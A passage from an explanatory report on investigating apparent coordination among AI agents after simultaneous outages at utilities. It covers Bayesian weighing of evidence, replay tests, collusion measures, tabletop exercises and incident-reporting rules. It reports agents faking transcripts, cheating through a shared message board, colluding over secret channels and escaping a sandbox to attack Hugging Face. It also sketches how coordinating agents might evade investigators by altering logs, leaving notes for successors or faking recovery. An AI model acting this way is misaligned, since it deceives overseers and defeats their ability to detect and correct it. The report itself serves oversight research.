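- The twelve had no model or update in common. Eight ran the same model, but the other four did not.
- The halted systems were still running, and the one in Ohio kept requesting data about the grid. When engineers disconnected it, a system in another state began sending the same requests.

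Every number in the next table is an assumption chosen to show the method. "Cascade" includes contagion, and "coordination" includes tacit and explicit coordination.

| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood of simultaneous onset | Likelihood of no shared model or update | Likelihood of takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | 60% | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Cascade | 30% | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| Coincidence | 9% | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
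| Coordination | 1% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Multiplying each explanation's prior probability by the probability of a simultaneous onset under that explanation gives 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 for common cause, 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 for cascade, 0.09 × 0.001 = 0.00009 for coincidence and 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003 for coordination. These products add up to 0.31809, so the updated probability of coordination is 0.003 ÷ 0.31809, or 0.9 per cent. The updated probabilities of all four explanations are the priors for the next piece of evidence.

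| Explanation | Prior | After simultaneous onset | After no shared model or update | After takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | 60% | 94.3% | 73.4% | 21.7% |
| Cascade | 30% | 4.7% | 22.0% | 13.0% |
| Coincidence | 9% | 0.03% | 0.2% | 0.07% |
| Coordination | 1% | 0.9% | 4.4% | 65.2% |

The simultaneous onset, which would alarm the public most, makes coordination slightly less likely, because it is more to be expected from a common cause than from coordination. The lack of a shared model or update raises the probability of coordination to about 4 per cent, mainly because it makes a common cause less likely. Only the takeover makes coordination the leading explanation, and even then the chance of another explanation is about one in three.

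The result depends heavily on the prior. The next table varies the prior for coordination and keeps the priors for the other three explanations in the same proportions to one another.

| Prior for coordination | After onset and no shared model or update | After takeover as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 1.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 16% |
| 1% | 4.4% | 65% |
| 5% | 19% | 91% |
| 10% | 34% | 95% |

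Two officials could therefore accept the same evidence and the same likelihoods and still reach estimates of 16 and 95 per cent. More evidence would eventually bring their estimates together, but they might have to act before it arrived.

The likelihoods can be disputed too. The figure of 0.05 is based on the assumption that most common causes are a shared model or update, but all twelve utilities also read the same weather feed. Someone who thought the feed was a plausible common cause might raise the figure to 0.3, which would lower the final probability of coordination from 65 to 31 per cent.

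The calculation also assumes that the signs are independent for any given cause, which lets investigators multiply the likelihoods together. For example, if the cause is a shared fault, the lack of a shared model or update must not make a takeover any more or less likely.

The calculation assumes that the three signs are independent, which could easily be false. Suppose a contractor had installed the same management software at all twelve utilities, and nobody had listed it among the things they shared. A fault in that software could halt every system at once, and the software might also routinely hand a disconnected system's work to another. The three signs would then have one innocent cause, but the calculation would count them as three separate pieces of evidence.

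Kovacic and colleagues deal with this by working out the strength of each new factor given the ones already found. Suppose investigators think that, after a simultaneous halt with no shared model or update, a common cause would produce a takeover 20 per cent of the time rather than 1 per cent. The final probability of coordination is then about 13 per cent. The investigators should therefore find out whether any such software exists before they rely on the takeover.

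Signs can also be stronger evidence in combination, even when they are independent given each explanation. On its own, the lack of a shared model or update is 1.8 times as likely under coordination as under the other three explanations taken together. Once the simultaneous onset has made a common cause the main alternative, the ratio rises to 4.8, because the lack of a shared model or update counts most against a common cause. An investigator who calculated the strength of each of the three signs separately and multiplied the results would put the probability of coordination at about 40 per cent instead of 65.

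## Why can records alone mislead, and what tests would settle it?

Under Bayes' rule, evidence helps investigators choose between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than the other. Some records can't distinguish the explanations, however many investigators collect, because one system influencing another can leave the same traces as a cause they share. In those cases, investigators have to change something and see what happens.

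### Screening off

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the basic rule in *The Direction of Time* (1956). If two events occur together more often than chance predicts, either one causes the other or they have a common cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) puts numbers to his example of a travelling theatre troupe whose two leading actors usually eat together. The food is tainted on 10 per cent of nights. Each actor has an 80 per cent chance of falling ill after a tainted meal and a 10 per cent chance otherwise, so each is ill on 17 per cent of nights. If the illnesses were independent, both actors would be ill on 0.17², or 2.9 per cent, of nights. The actual figure is

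(0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8) + (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 7.3 per cent

On nights with tainted food, both actors are ill 64 per cent of the time, which is exactly 0.8 × 0.8. Anyone who knows the food was tainted learns nothing more about one actor from the other's illness. In Reichenbach's term, the food "screens off" one illness from the other. If the actors also infected each other, some correlation would remain after separating the nights with tainted food from the rest.

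Investigators can do the same with AI agents by comparing only those that had the same model, instructions and inputs. If the agents' actions are still correlated, either the agents influence one another or they share something else that nobody has recorded, perhaps something as obscure as a source of random numbers.

The principle is about events that recur, but twelve utilities halting once is a single event, like one night on which both actors are ill. On such a night, the chance that the food was tainted is 0.064 ÷ 0.073, or about 88 per cent, so the food was fine on roughly one such night in eight.

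### The reflection problem

A long history of similar incidents doesn't always help either. The economist Charles Manski showed why in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1993), a paper on whether a group's average behaviour influences its members.

Suppose every agent in a group receives the same warning, of strength z. Let m be the share of the group that halts, γ the direct effect of the warning, and β the effect of the group's halting on each member. Then

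m = γz + βm, so m = γz ÷ (1 − β)

The records show m and z but not β or γ, and very different combinations fit them equally well.

| Influence of the group (β) | Direct effect (γ) | Share halting after a full-strength warning | Share halting after a half-strength warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 60% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 60% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 0.06 | 60% | 30% |

In the top row the agents ignore each other, while in the bottom row nearly all the halting comes from agents influencing each other. We could not tell the two cases apart even with a thousand more incidents of this kind. Manski called this the reflection problem because the group's average reflects the same behaviour it is supposed to explain.

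Incidents are more useful when only some agents received the warning. Suppose a quarter of one group received it and three-quarters of another. If agents did not influence one another, those that missed the warning would halt equally often in both groups. With β = 0.5 and γ = 0.3, they would halt 7.5 per cent of the time in the first group and 22.5 per cent in the second.

Even that comparison can't show whether agents are responding to their neighbours' halting or to the warnings their neighbours received, because both would produce the same records. Engineers could test this by preventing some agents from halting. The others would then halt less only if they were responding to the halts.

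Investigators also need to know which agents can observe which, and Manski proved that they cannot work this out from behaviour alone. Timing helps only if they know how long an influence takes to act. Manski concluded that studies of social influence should keep relying on experiments and on people's own accounts of their reasons. The closest equivalent for an agent is its written reasoning, but OpenAI's agents faked parts of their transcripts.

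### Shared training and messages

Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, reached a similar result for networks. They begin by asking whether you would jump off a bridge if your friend did. Ian might jump after his friend Joey because Joey inspired him. But the two might have become friends because both love thrills, or the bridge might be collapsing.

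Joey's jump is evidence that he loves thrills, and his friendship with Ian is evidence that Ian does too. Because loving thrills makes Ian more likely to jump, Joey's behaviour predicts Ian's even if neither influences the other. Shalizi and Thomas proved that when the relevant trait is unmeasured, observations of who is linked to whom and who did what cannot separate influence from similarity without strong assumptions.

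The same problem arises for agents that share training and can also exchange messages. Suppose 1,000 instances of one model are taking a test, and half of them have impossible tasks. Agents with impossible tasks cheat 80 per cent of the time and the others 10 per cent, whatever messages they read. But 90 per cent of the agents with impossible tasks go looking for help and find a message board, compared with 10 per cent of the others. The cheating rates are then

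- on the board: (450 × 0.8 + 50 × 0.1) ÷ 500 = 73 per cent
- off the board: (50 × 0.8 + 450 × 0.1) ÷ 500 = 17 per cent

The board looks like a strong bad influence, although it has no effect. If investigators know which tasks were impossible, they can compare agents that had the same kind of task, and the difference disappears. The agents on the real board in the OpenAI incident also had mostly unsolved tasks, so a simple comparison with agents that never found it would exaggerate its effect.

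Even when only one of two agents reads the other's messages, records can show a pattern that looks like influence where there is none. Influence should make the writer's past behaviour a better guide to the reader's behaviour than the reader's past behaviour is to the writer's. Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network of 400 people 5,000 times with no influence, and this asymmetry still appeared in about 77 per cent of the simulations. It arose because people with some traits were more likely to be named as friends.

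To separate likeness from influence, investigators need a record of everything that affects agents' behaviour through the shared trait, or of everything about that trait that affects which agents are linked. This is rarely possible for people. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) notes that it would take great control over data collection and very detailed, expensive data. A company that runs AI agents has much of that control. It can log each agent's model version, instructions, inputs and tool results, although it may not log them all or keep the logs.

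It also helps to compare an agent with an equally similar one that could not have influenced it, such as the writer of a message that went unopened because the recipient shut down first. If agents resemble the writers of messages they never opened as closely as the writers of messages they read, the similarity they already had is probably enough to explain the pattern.

Statistical corrections help partly. Shalizi and McFowland (2016), in *Estimating Causal Peer Influence in Homophilous Social Networks by Inferring Latent Locations*, showed that the overall pattern of links can reveal the hidden traits if the network grew in certain ways. Networks of AI agents may not meet this condition, because their links may reflect a supplier's default settings. *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects* (2017) compared several corrections with the results of a very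 large randomised experiment. The corrections varied substantially in accuracy, and the experiment was needed to tell which ones to trust.

### Tests that change one thing

The table gives the results that each explanation predicts for four tests.

| Explanation | Cut a link | Undo a shared update | Replace one system's model | Replay the inputs to an isolated copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coincidence | No effect on the others | Helps one system at most | Helps only if that model was at fault | Copies of different systems fail for different reasons, if at all |
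| Common cause | No effect | All recover if the update was the cause | That system recovers if its model was the cause | Fails without anything from the other systems |
| Cascade | Stops load from shifting, but may cut off a needed service | Helps only if it repairs the first system to fail | Little effect | Fails only if the replay includes the extra load or lost service |
| Contagion | Spread stops on that route | Little effect once the message is out | Depends on whether the new model believes the message | Fails only with the message in its inputs |
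| Tacit coordination | Little effect if agents can still observe each other | Ends it only if the update created the tendency | The others adjust to the new model | Acts differently if investigators change what it sees the others do |
| Explicit coordination | Joint action falters or moves to another channel | Ends it only if the update created the tendency | The new model doesn't know the plan until it reads or hears of it | Follows the plan only with the messages in its inputs |
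| Human attacker | No effect unless it was the way in | Helps if the update let the attacker in | Little effect while the attacker has access | Works normally unless the inputs include the attacker's commands |

**Cutting a link** between agents is quick, but on a power grid it could cause the failure it is meant to investigate. Utilities that cannot run without their neighbours' forecasts would stop, which would look like proof of a cascade. Blocking free text between the agents while letting the numbers through would be safer. Agents that noticed the interruption could carry out a plan they had already agreed, switch to another channel or wait until the link returned.

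OpenAI in effect ran this test when it erased the agents' message board. A new board appeared, but new agents with the same impossible tasks could have invented it themselves, so it didn't show that a plan had survived.

Undoing a shared update may restore old defects and security holes. It also usually involves a restart, which can fix a system by itself. To separate the two effects, investigators could roll back the update at six of the twelve utilities, chosen at random, and only restart the other six. If exactly the six that were rolled back recovered, the update would almost certainly be to blame, since if those six had been going to recover anyway, the chance of picking exactly them would be 1 in 924. If all twelve recovered, the restart might have been enough, the trigger might have passed, or the six that were rolled back might have helped the others.

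A coordinating agent that noticed the rollback could go back to work immediately to make it look as if the update had caused the failure. The sham restarts make this harder as long as the agents can't tell which version they are running.

**Replacing one system's model** puts a new model in control of real equipment, so staff would have to limit what it can do. If the new model fails too, the old one could still be at fault, because different models often make the same mistakes. The old instance may also have left notes with instructions for its replacement. Engineers can wipe the notes, but this changes the agent's memory as well as its model, so they should also restart a second system on the old model with its memory wiped and compare the two.

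### Replaying an incident

A replay gives a copy of the agent the inputs it received before the failure. It doesn't affect the live system, but investigators need the same model, a saved copy of the agent's surroundings and a convincing imitation of the outside world. They also need a lot of computing power. METR estimates that its investigation at OpenAI used about $400,000 of computing credit, which OpenAI provided free. METR has since said that independent investigators should be able to run the models and reproduce their behaviour in similar situations, according to the news site The Decoder.

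In the Ohio example, investigators could replay the minutes before 2:10 to a copy of the agent in four versions, with and without the malformed weather data and with and without another agent's warning about tampering. If the copy halts only in the versions that include the weather data, the data is the likely cause, and the same reasoning applies to the warning.

If either of two causes is enough to produce a failure, removing one at a time won't prevent it, and an investigator who tried only that would wrongly clear both. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) includes a method for dividing responsibility between causes that interact like this. It re-runs a step many times and measures how much the probability of each outcome changes. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a version for groups of agents, which keeps the history fixed and tries different messages from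 one agent.

*CausalFlow* (2026) uses a looser rule. It replaces a step, re-runs everything after it, and holds the step responsible if at least one replacement turns failure into success. This is a good way to find repairs but a weaker way to find causes, because a replacement can prevent a failure that the original step didn't cause. For example, a clever enough action at 2:09 might have saved the Ohio system from almost any fault.

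A replay can also go wrong without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, then restored five copies of each. The copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases at a tool failure rate of 5 per cent, and in 20 cases at a rate of 20 per cent. They differed because the saved states left out the position in the sequence of random numbers. Restoring that position too made every copy match the original.

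This test used a fixed program to choose the actions, so it doesn't show how far a language model would drift, but it does show that agreement between copies proves little. Investigators should first replay the incident with nothing changed and check that the replay matches the original. If the model's answers vary between replays, they have to run many and compare how often each outcome occurs.

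Pakhomov and Nijkamp also describe more precise changes to an agent's history. Investigators can repair an error in it, insert one, or replace a stretch of it with harmless text of the same length. They can also keep a message word for word and change only its apparent sender. In one experiment Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, models were 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to correct a false claim when it seemed to come from a user, a tool or a memory than when it seemed to be their own thought. Changing the sender could show whether the Ohio agent halted because of the warning's content or because another agent had sent it.

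The copy may realise it is being tested, perhaps because a clock is wrong or nobody answers its messages. OpenAI's agents changed their behaviour to suit a scorer they had imagined. If a copy halts with no messages in its inputs, that is strong evidence that the halt didn't need coordination, unless the copy is faking a fault. If it keeps working, the evidence is weaker, because it may have missed the messages or may be behaving well for the investigators.

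### Riedl's measure of synergy

Some researchers have tried to measure coordination directly. The score that Riedl developed for the number-guessing game uses mutual information, written I(X; T), which is the amount that knowing X tells you about T. A fair coin toss contains one bit of information. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, divide what two agents' actions, X₁ and X₂, tell you about a target T into four parts:

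I(X₁, X₂; T) = redundant + unique to agent 1 + unique to agent 2 + synergy

Redundant information is available from either agent, while synergy is available only from both together. In Riedl's pairwise score, T is what the two agents do next. The equation doesn't fix the size of each part, so researchers have to choose a definition. One common choice sets the redundant part equal to the smaller of I(X₁; T) and I(X₂; T), which gives

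synergy = I(X₁, X₂; T) − the larger of I(X₁; T) and I(X₂; T)

Suppose two dispatch agents, one in Ohio and one in Indiana, each decide every minute whether to send power to the other state. Investigators have many short records of these decisions, and each agent's first choice is equally likely to be yes or no.

| Pattern | Ohio alone | Indiana alone | Both together | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
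| Both obey one shared signal and then repeat that choice | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Ohio sends power if exactly one of them did so last time, and Indiana chooses at random | 0 | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Each chooses separately and then repeats its own choice | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits | 1 bit |

The top row shows a common cause, and its score of zero fits Riedl and Rosas's point that cloned or synchronised parts provide only redundant information. In the middle row, neither agent's record predicts anything alone, but the two together predict Ohio's next move.

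The bottom row is a false alarm, since the agents are unconnected. Investigators can catch it by pairing Ohio's record from one day with Indiana's from another. The score in the bottom row stays at one bit, so a connection can't be the cause, while the score in the middle row falls to zero. Riedl's time-shifted copies of the guesses serve the same purpose.

Even real synergy doesn't prove that agents take account of each other. Ohio's agent might have no information about Indiana's and just be reacting to a meter that shows an imbalance when only one state sends power. In the guessing game, the feedback "too high" similarly depended on everyone's guesses. A low synergy score doesn't rule out coordination, because a cartel that matches prices to the penny produces mostly redundant information.

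Riedl ran 200 groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. The pairwise score was significantly above that of the shuffled records in 37 per cent of groups with plain instructions and 44 per cent of groups whose agents had personalities. When agents with personalities were also told to think about what the others might do, the figure was 18 per cent. The last condition produced the most coordination, so a high pairwise score is not a reliable sign of coordination. A different score, which measured how well three agents' guesses together predicted the group's next error, did distinguish that condition.

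A further score measures how well the group's current error predicts its next error, then subtracts how well each agent's guess predicts it. About 3.5 per cent of individual groups passed at the 5 per cent level, which is no more than chance would produce. The combined result for all 600 groups was highly significant, but investigators of an outage have only one group to test.

### Colosseum

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, measure collusion by its effect on a shared task. Their agents schedule meetings, assign software jobs or transfer patients between hospitals, and the researchers know how well the group could have done. An agent's regret is the difference between the reward it received and the most it could have received, given what the others did. The advantage of a suspected coalition is

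average regret of the other agents − average regret of the coalition

If the others fall short by 0.30 on average and the coalition by 0.10, the coalition's advantage is 0.20.

In the main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents a secret channel without suggesting that they misuse it, and compared the results with runs that had only a public channel. They tested 19 models, with 20 runs each. A separate model, GPT-5.4, read the messages and rated them for collusion from 0 to 5.

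| Models that showed | No instruction to collude | Instructed to maximise the pair's own reward |
|---|---|---|
| A higher coalition advantage | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| A collusion rating at least one point higher | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Nakamura and colleagues describe the left-hand column as evidence of mostly hidden collusion, but the count alone is weak evidence because it includes any increase in advantage, however small. If the secret channel had made no difference, each model would have had about an even chance of showing an increase, and 11 or more of the 19 would have done so about a third of the time. By contrast, 15 of 19 would happen by luck only about once in 100 tries. The pair may also have done better because they had more room to talk, and the experiment could not separate that effect from the effect of secrecy.

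The results show why investigators should check both words and actions. Some agents used their messages to plan collusion but often chose actions that weren't collusive, a pattern Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". Across the 19 models, the ratings of the messages correlated only weakly, and slightly negatively, with the advantage the pair gained. The researchers did not measure whether the models realised they were in a test.

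Neither Riedl nor Nakamura and colleagues applied their measures to a real incident, though Nakamura and colleagues cite the OpenAI–Hugging Face case as a reason for their work. Riedl's measure needs many comparable rounds, but each of the twelve utilities halted only once. Riedl and Rosas add that a full breakdown becomes unworkable with six or more sources, so investigators would have to examine the agents in small subsets. Examining the 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board two at a time would mean checking 719,400 pairs.

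Colosseum's measure needs a known best result and a list of suspected coalition members. Engineers could perhaps calculate how the utilities should have shared their power that afternoon. But they would have to choose the suspects without looking at which utilities did well. If they picked the utilities that did well, the coalition would show an advantage whether or not anyone had colluded.

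## What can officials do before they know the cause?

Replays and rollbacks take time. METR's last visit to OpenAI came more than a month after the attack on Hugging Face, but officials facing twelve halted utilities would have to make their first decisions within the hour. They can guess the cause and act on the guess, or start with steps that make sense whatever the cause. RAND, an American research organisation, has run exercises that show how much people's choices depend on what they guess the cause to be.

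### RAND's exercises

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario called "Robot Insurgency", which four groups worked through in 2025. The participants played the senior US National Security Council officials who advise the president. In the first of two turns, a cyberattack had hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the country, and 26 people had died in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was behind it. In the second turn, a week later, the participants learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through computer systems worldwide. The agents' motive was unknown.

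Before they had the answer, the players wanted very different things depending on whom they suspected.

| Supposed attacker | Preferred response | Role of China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | Opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
| Rogue AI agents | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agents spreading | Essential partner |

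The United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its help in the same week, so the players wanted a faster way to identify the attacker. They also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them to act more aggressively. This is dangerous because officials who don't know the cause have good reason to prefer steps they can reverse.

Each exercise lasted two hours and had between 11 and 14 players, and only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials. Smith and colleagues report which arguments came up, but not how many players favoured each response. The briefing called the event a cyberattack from the start, which gave the players little reason to consider coincidence or a shared fault. The players learned the cause in the second turn, so the exercises can't show whether officials would have worked it out. They also can't show whether any of the responses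 would have succeeded.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a different scenario, run with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In groups of 15 to 20, the officials acted as a cabinet while criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional model the government had helped fund, for cyberattacks. They had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also had no reliable way to check what FlowGPT's developer told them about the model's risks.

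Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found the same lack of thresholds for incidents in which people can no longer adequately constrain an autonomous AI system. Governments and developers have not agreed which warning signs matter or when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Somani and colleagues recommend shared criteria for detecting such incidents. In the first hour, though, a threshold would have to depend on something officials can already see, such as the number of utilities that have halted, because waiting until they know the cause would delay the response too long.

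### Missed coordination and false alarms

Officials who mistake coordination for a local fault give the agents more time. They may also destroy evidence while repairing the fault, as OpenAI did when it rebuilt its package store. The mistake is hard to notice because the repaired system works again, which seems to confirm the diagnosis.

A false alarm usually does its damage sooner than a missed warning. Utilities that disconnect from one another lose forecasts and spare power, and officials may blame an innocent company or country. Meanwhile, the real flaw stays in every affected system. Mengesha (2026) adds in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that false alarms erode credibility and create pressure to relax standards, whereas missed warnings let harm build up unnoticed. Early reassurance can also damage officials' credibility. Mullin called the November outages unrelated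 while investigators were still working on several of them.

Which mistake is worse depends on the step officials are considering. Let p be the probability that the agents are coordinating, B the benefit of the step if they are, and C its net cost if they aren't. The step is worth taking if

pB > (1 − p)C, which means p > C ÷ (B + C)

Suppose again that 40 utilities use AI dispatch systems, and that 12 of these systems have halted and 28 still work. The amounts in the table are assumptions, in millions of dollars.

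| Step | B | C | Worth taking if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy every system's logs to separate storage | 50 | Below 0 | Any value |
| Block free text between the agents | 60 | 2 | 3% |
| Run ten of the working utilities by hand | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| Shut down all 28 working systems | 200 | 400 | 67% |

Copying the logs does more good than harm even if the systems aren't coordinating, because engineers also need the logs to find an ordinary fault. In the earlier calculation, the probability of coordination was 4.4 per cent before another system took over the Ohio system's requests and 65 per cent afterwards. At 4.4 per cent, officials should copy the logs and block free text. At 65 per cent, they should also run ten utilities by hand, but the probability is still slightly too low to justify a general shutdown.

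Officials can agree on a step without agreeing on p. If one official puts p at 16 per cent and another at 95 per cent, as in the earlier example with different priors, both should still block free text, but they would disagree about the two more expensive steps.

The formula leaves out the harm that could occur while officials wait for better evidence. If the number of halted systems doubles every 20 minutes, it will be eight times as high after an hour. If no system has halted since 2:19, investigating for another hour will probably do little harm, although coordinating agents could also be waiting.

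### Steps that help under every explanation

RAND's players looked for "no-regret" steps, which they would take whoever the attacker was. They chose to strengthen the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Isolating a data centre is a no-regret step only if hospitals and utilities can manage without it. The players had been told they were under attack, but if the cause were a cascading failure, isolating a data centre could bring down more systems.

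The safest first step for the utilities is to preserve the evidence. Before restarting a halted system, engineers should copy its logs, the agent's memory and recent messages, and the machine's state to storage that no agent can reach. If lives depend on a quick restart, they can restore most of the machines and leave one untouched.

Operators can also postpone routine updates and stop launching new agents. This keeps a faulty update from reaching more systems and limits how many new agents could join any coordination. The pause does harm only if it delays a repair, so repairs should be exempt. Automatic limits, such as an hourly cap on power cuts, protect customers whether the cause is a malfunction or coordination.

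Sharing information across operators takes little effort and can reveal what no single operator could find, as it did for Hugging Face and OpenAI. Each utility could tell the others when its system halted, which model and suppliers it uses, what the agent had just received and which unfamiliar addresses it had contacted. Utilities that kept working should share their details too, since investigators need them for comparison. The operators should also talk over a channel the agents can't read. Players in one of RAND's runs pointed out that a rogue AI might have compromised ordinary telecommunications, so even a list of phone numbers may not be enough.

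It is safer to isolate the systems in stages. Of the 28 that still work, two run the same model as eight of the halted ones. Officials could sensibly start with those two, which are the most likely to fail next if the model has a flaw and the most likely to join in if its instances are coordinating. Before isolating each agent, staff should be ready to run its utility by hand, and they should keep sending numerical forecasts to the neighbours. If the utilities fetch forecasts every three minutes, engineers should wait more than three minutes between stages so that they can see any effect.

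If officials cut links one at a time, the first cut may warn coordinating agents. When the evidence already points towards coordination, officials may have to cut several links at once and accept that they will learn less from each cut.

### When a general shutdown does harm

Other steps help under one explanation and make things worse under another.

| Step | Helps if | Does harm if |
|---|---|---|
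| Restart every halted system | The fault was temporary | Waiting work overwhelms the systems, or agents left instructions for their successors |
| Switch to another company's model | The old model was at fault | Many customers switch at once and overload the new supplier |
| Cut every link between utilities | Agents are passing on a false warning or a plan | The systems need each other's data |
| Shut down every AI system | The agents are coordinating, or a widely used model is dangerous | Hospitals or grids have nothing to replace it |

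Suppose there are enough staff to run the 12 halted utilities and 10 others by hand. Shutting down the remaining 28 AI systems would leave 18 utilities with nobody in control. If the original failure was a cascade, the shutdown would spread it further than it might have gone by itself.

In all four runs of RAND's exercise, players doubted that the US government could carry out a widespread shutdown. The government would need to know which robots, vehicles and control systems were in use and get the companies that make and run them, some of them abroad, to cooperate. Some players wanted physical switches because a compromised machine might ignore a command to switch off. Players in two runs also raised concerns about security and civil rights. A person or AI agent who gained control of a remote shutdown system could use it to cause the kind of outage it was meant to prevent.

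California is considering whether to let the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency. Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that include this power on 18 November 2026, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Stopping a model would also stop every agent that runs on it, including those doing useful work in hospitals. To use the power safely, officials would need to know which essential services rely on the model and how long each can do without it.

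What officials tell the public also matters. In two of RAND's runs, players argued over whether to encourage people to destroy machines that might be dangerous. Opponents said this could wreck equipment needed to end the crisis. If the machines had only received a faulty update, destroying them would turn a repairable outage into permanent damage.

Operators can make many of these choices in advance. Mengesha proposes a registry, run by a public authority, in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies record what they would do in specified scenarios. Each plan would state what triggers a response, what the response is and what resources are committed to it. The authority could then spot plans that clash, such as those of two utilities that each rely on the other for spare power. Companies might have to post a bond, which they would lose if they failed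 to respond when their own triggers were met.

Mengesha draws on arrangements for other dangers, such as the international health rules that require countries to report certain threats within a fixed time. But companies have reasons to resist, because a written trigger limits their freedom to decide later. Mengesha would let the authority restrict access to the plans, which seems wise because agents that could read them would know which signs to avoid.

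### Who could see the whole pattern?

In the Ohio example, the company behind the shared model might see eight of its customers' agents halt, but it would not see the other four. A grid operator could see the effects of all twelve stoppages on the power supply without knowing what the agents had told one another. The utilities have the most detailed records, but each has only its own.

RAND's players expected the government to depend on the owners of the affected networks for information, and on AI companies for much of the expertise to interpret it. Officials could therefore be relying most on the expertise of the company they most suspect. They also cannot assume that the company will notice a problem first. Outside researchers, not OpenAI or a regulator, discovered the agents that used a German wiki to exchange answers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report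 on the hijacked German wiki*.

Officials can join these partial views only if operators started keeping records before the incident. Each agent needs its own identifier, linked to its model version, its operator and whoever gave it the task. A shared login, like the one OpenAI's agents used in May, can't show which agent left a note. The operator should issue the identifiers and check them automatically, because an agent can type any name.

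The clocks have to agree as well. If two clocks may each be wrong by up to five seconds in either direction, investigators can be sure which of two events came first only if the recorded times are more than ten seconds apart, twice the maximum error. Agents could exchange many messages in that time. Every action also needs its own recorded time, so that investigators don't have to estimate it afterwards as METR did.

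Finally, operators need logs that agents can't alter. One method is to add to each entry a short code, called a hash, calculated from the entry before it. Changing an old entry then breaks the chain of codes after it. An agent that controlled the whole machine could recalculate the chain, so the system should regularly send the latest code to a separate machine. An agent may also write a false entry in the first place, so the equipment that carries out a command should record it.

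Such logs cost money to store and may contain patients' details or trade secrets. Operators could keep full logs for a few weeks and shorter records for longer, provided that an alarm automatically stops deletion.

### Reporting duties in late 2026

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to record serious incidents and report them to its AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice gives providers two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

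These rules suit an incident whose cause is unknown. For critical infrastructure, a reasonable suspicion that the model was involved is enough to start the two-day reporting period. The first report can be incomplete if the provider says so, and the root-cause analysis can come later. The provider then sends an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

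The duties have large gaps. A halt that staff reversed within an hour might not count as irreversible. The Next Web points out that agents can act against their developer's intentions without causing measurable harm, and then no deadline clearly applies. It also says the Act's reporting duty begins only once a model is on the market, and the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never released. But act legal says the code's commitments cover a model's whole life, so signatories such as OpenAI may have wider obligations. OpenAI did file a report about the German wiki, though the Commission would not say when.

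The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, including those in critical infrastructure, will not apply until 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that systems already on the market by then are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them. An AI dispatch system installed in Europe today could therefore avoid these duties for years, although other laws may require the utility to report a power cut.

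California requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that the duty covers only incidents involving deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm, such as more than $1 billion of damage, and that Illinois and New York have similar laws. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face attack, partly because the law excludes the kind of safety test it was running. The November recommendations would widen the duty.

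Members of the public can also submit reports through California's portal, which would suit outsiders like those who found the wiki. But other operators may never learn what the state receives. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and even the versions that go to legislators may have trade secrets removed, according to CalMatters (2025). The state will begin producing a summary report in 2027. An operator checking whether others have the same problem needs a few technical details within hours, so the state would have to share those separately from the confidential report.

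None of these deadlines is short enough for reports to guide decisions in the first hour. Reports could still help with later incidents by showing how often agents coordinate, the prior that had such a large effect in the utilities' example. The best public count comes from METR, which documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. To get a prior from that count, officials would also need to know how many ordinary failures occurred over the same period and how many of the 44 incidents involved agents working together.

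### Are invited investigators independent?

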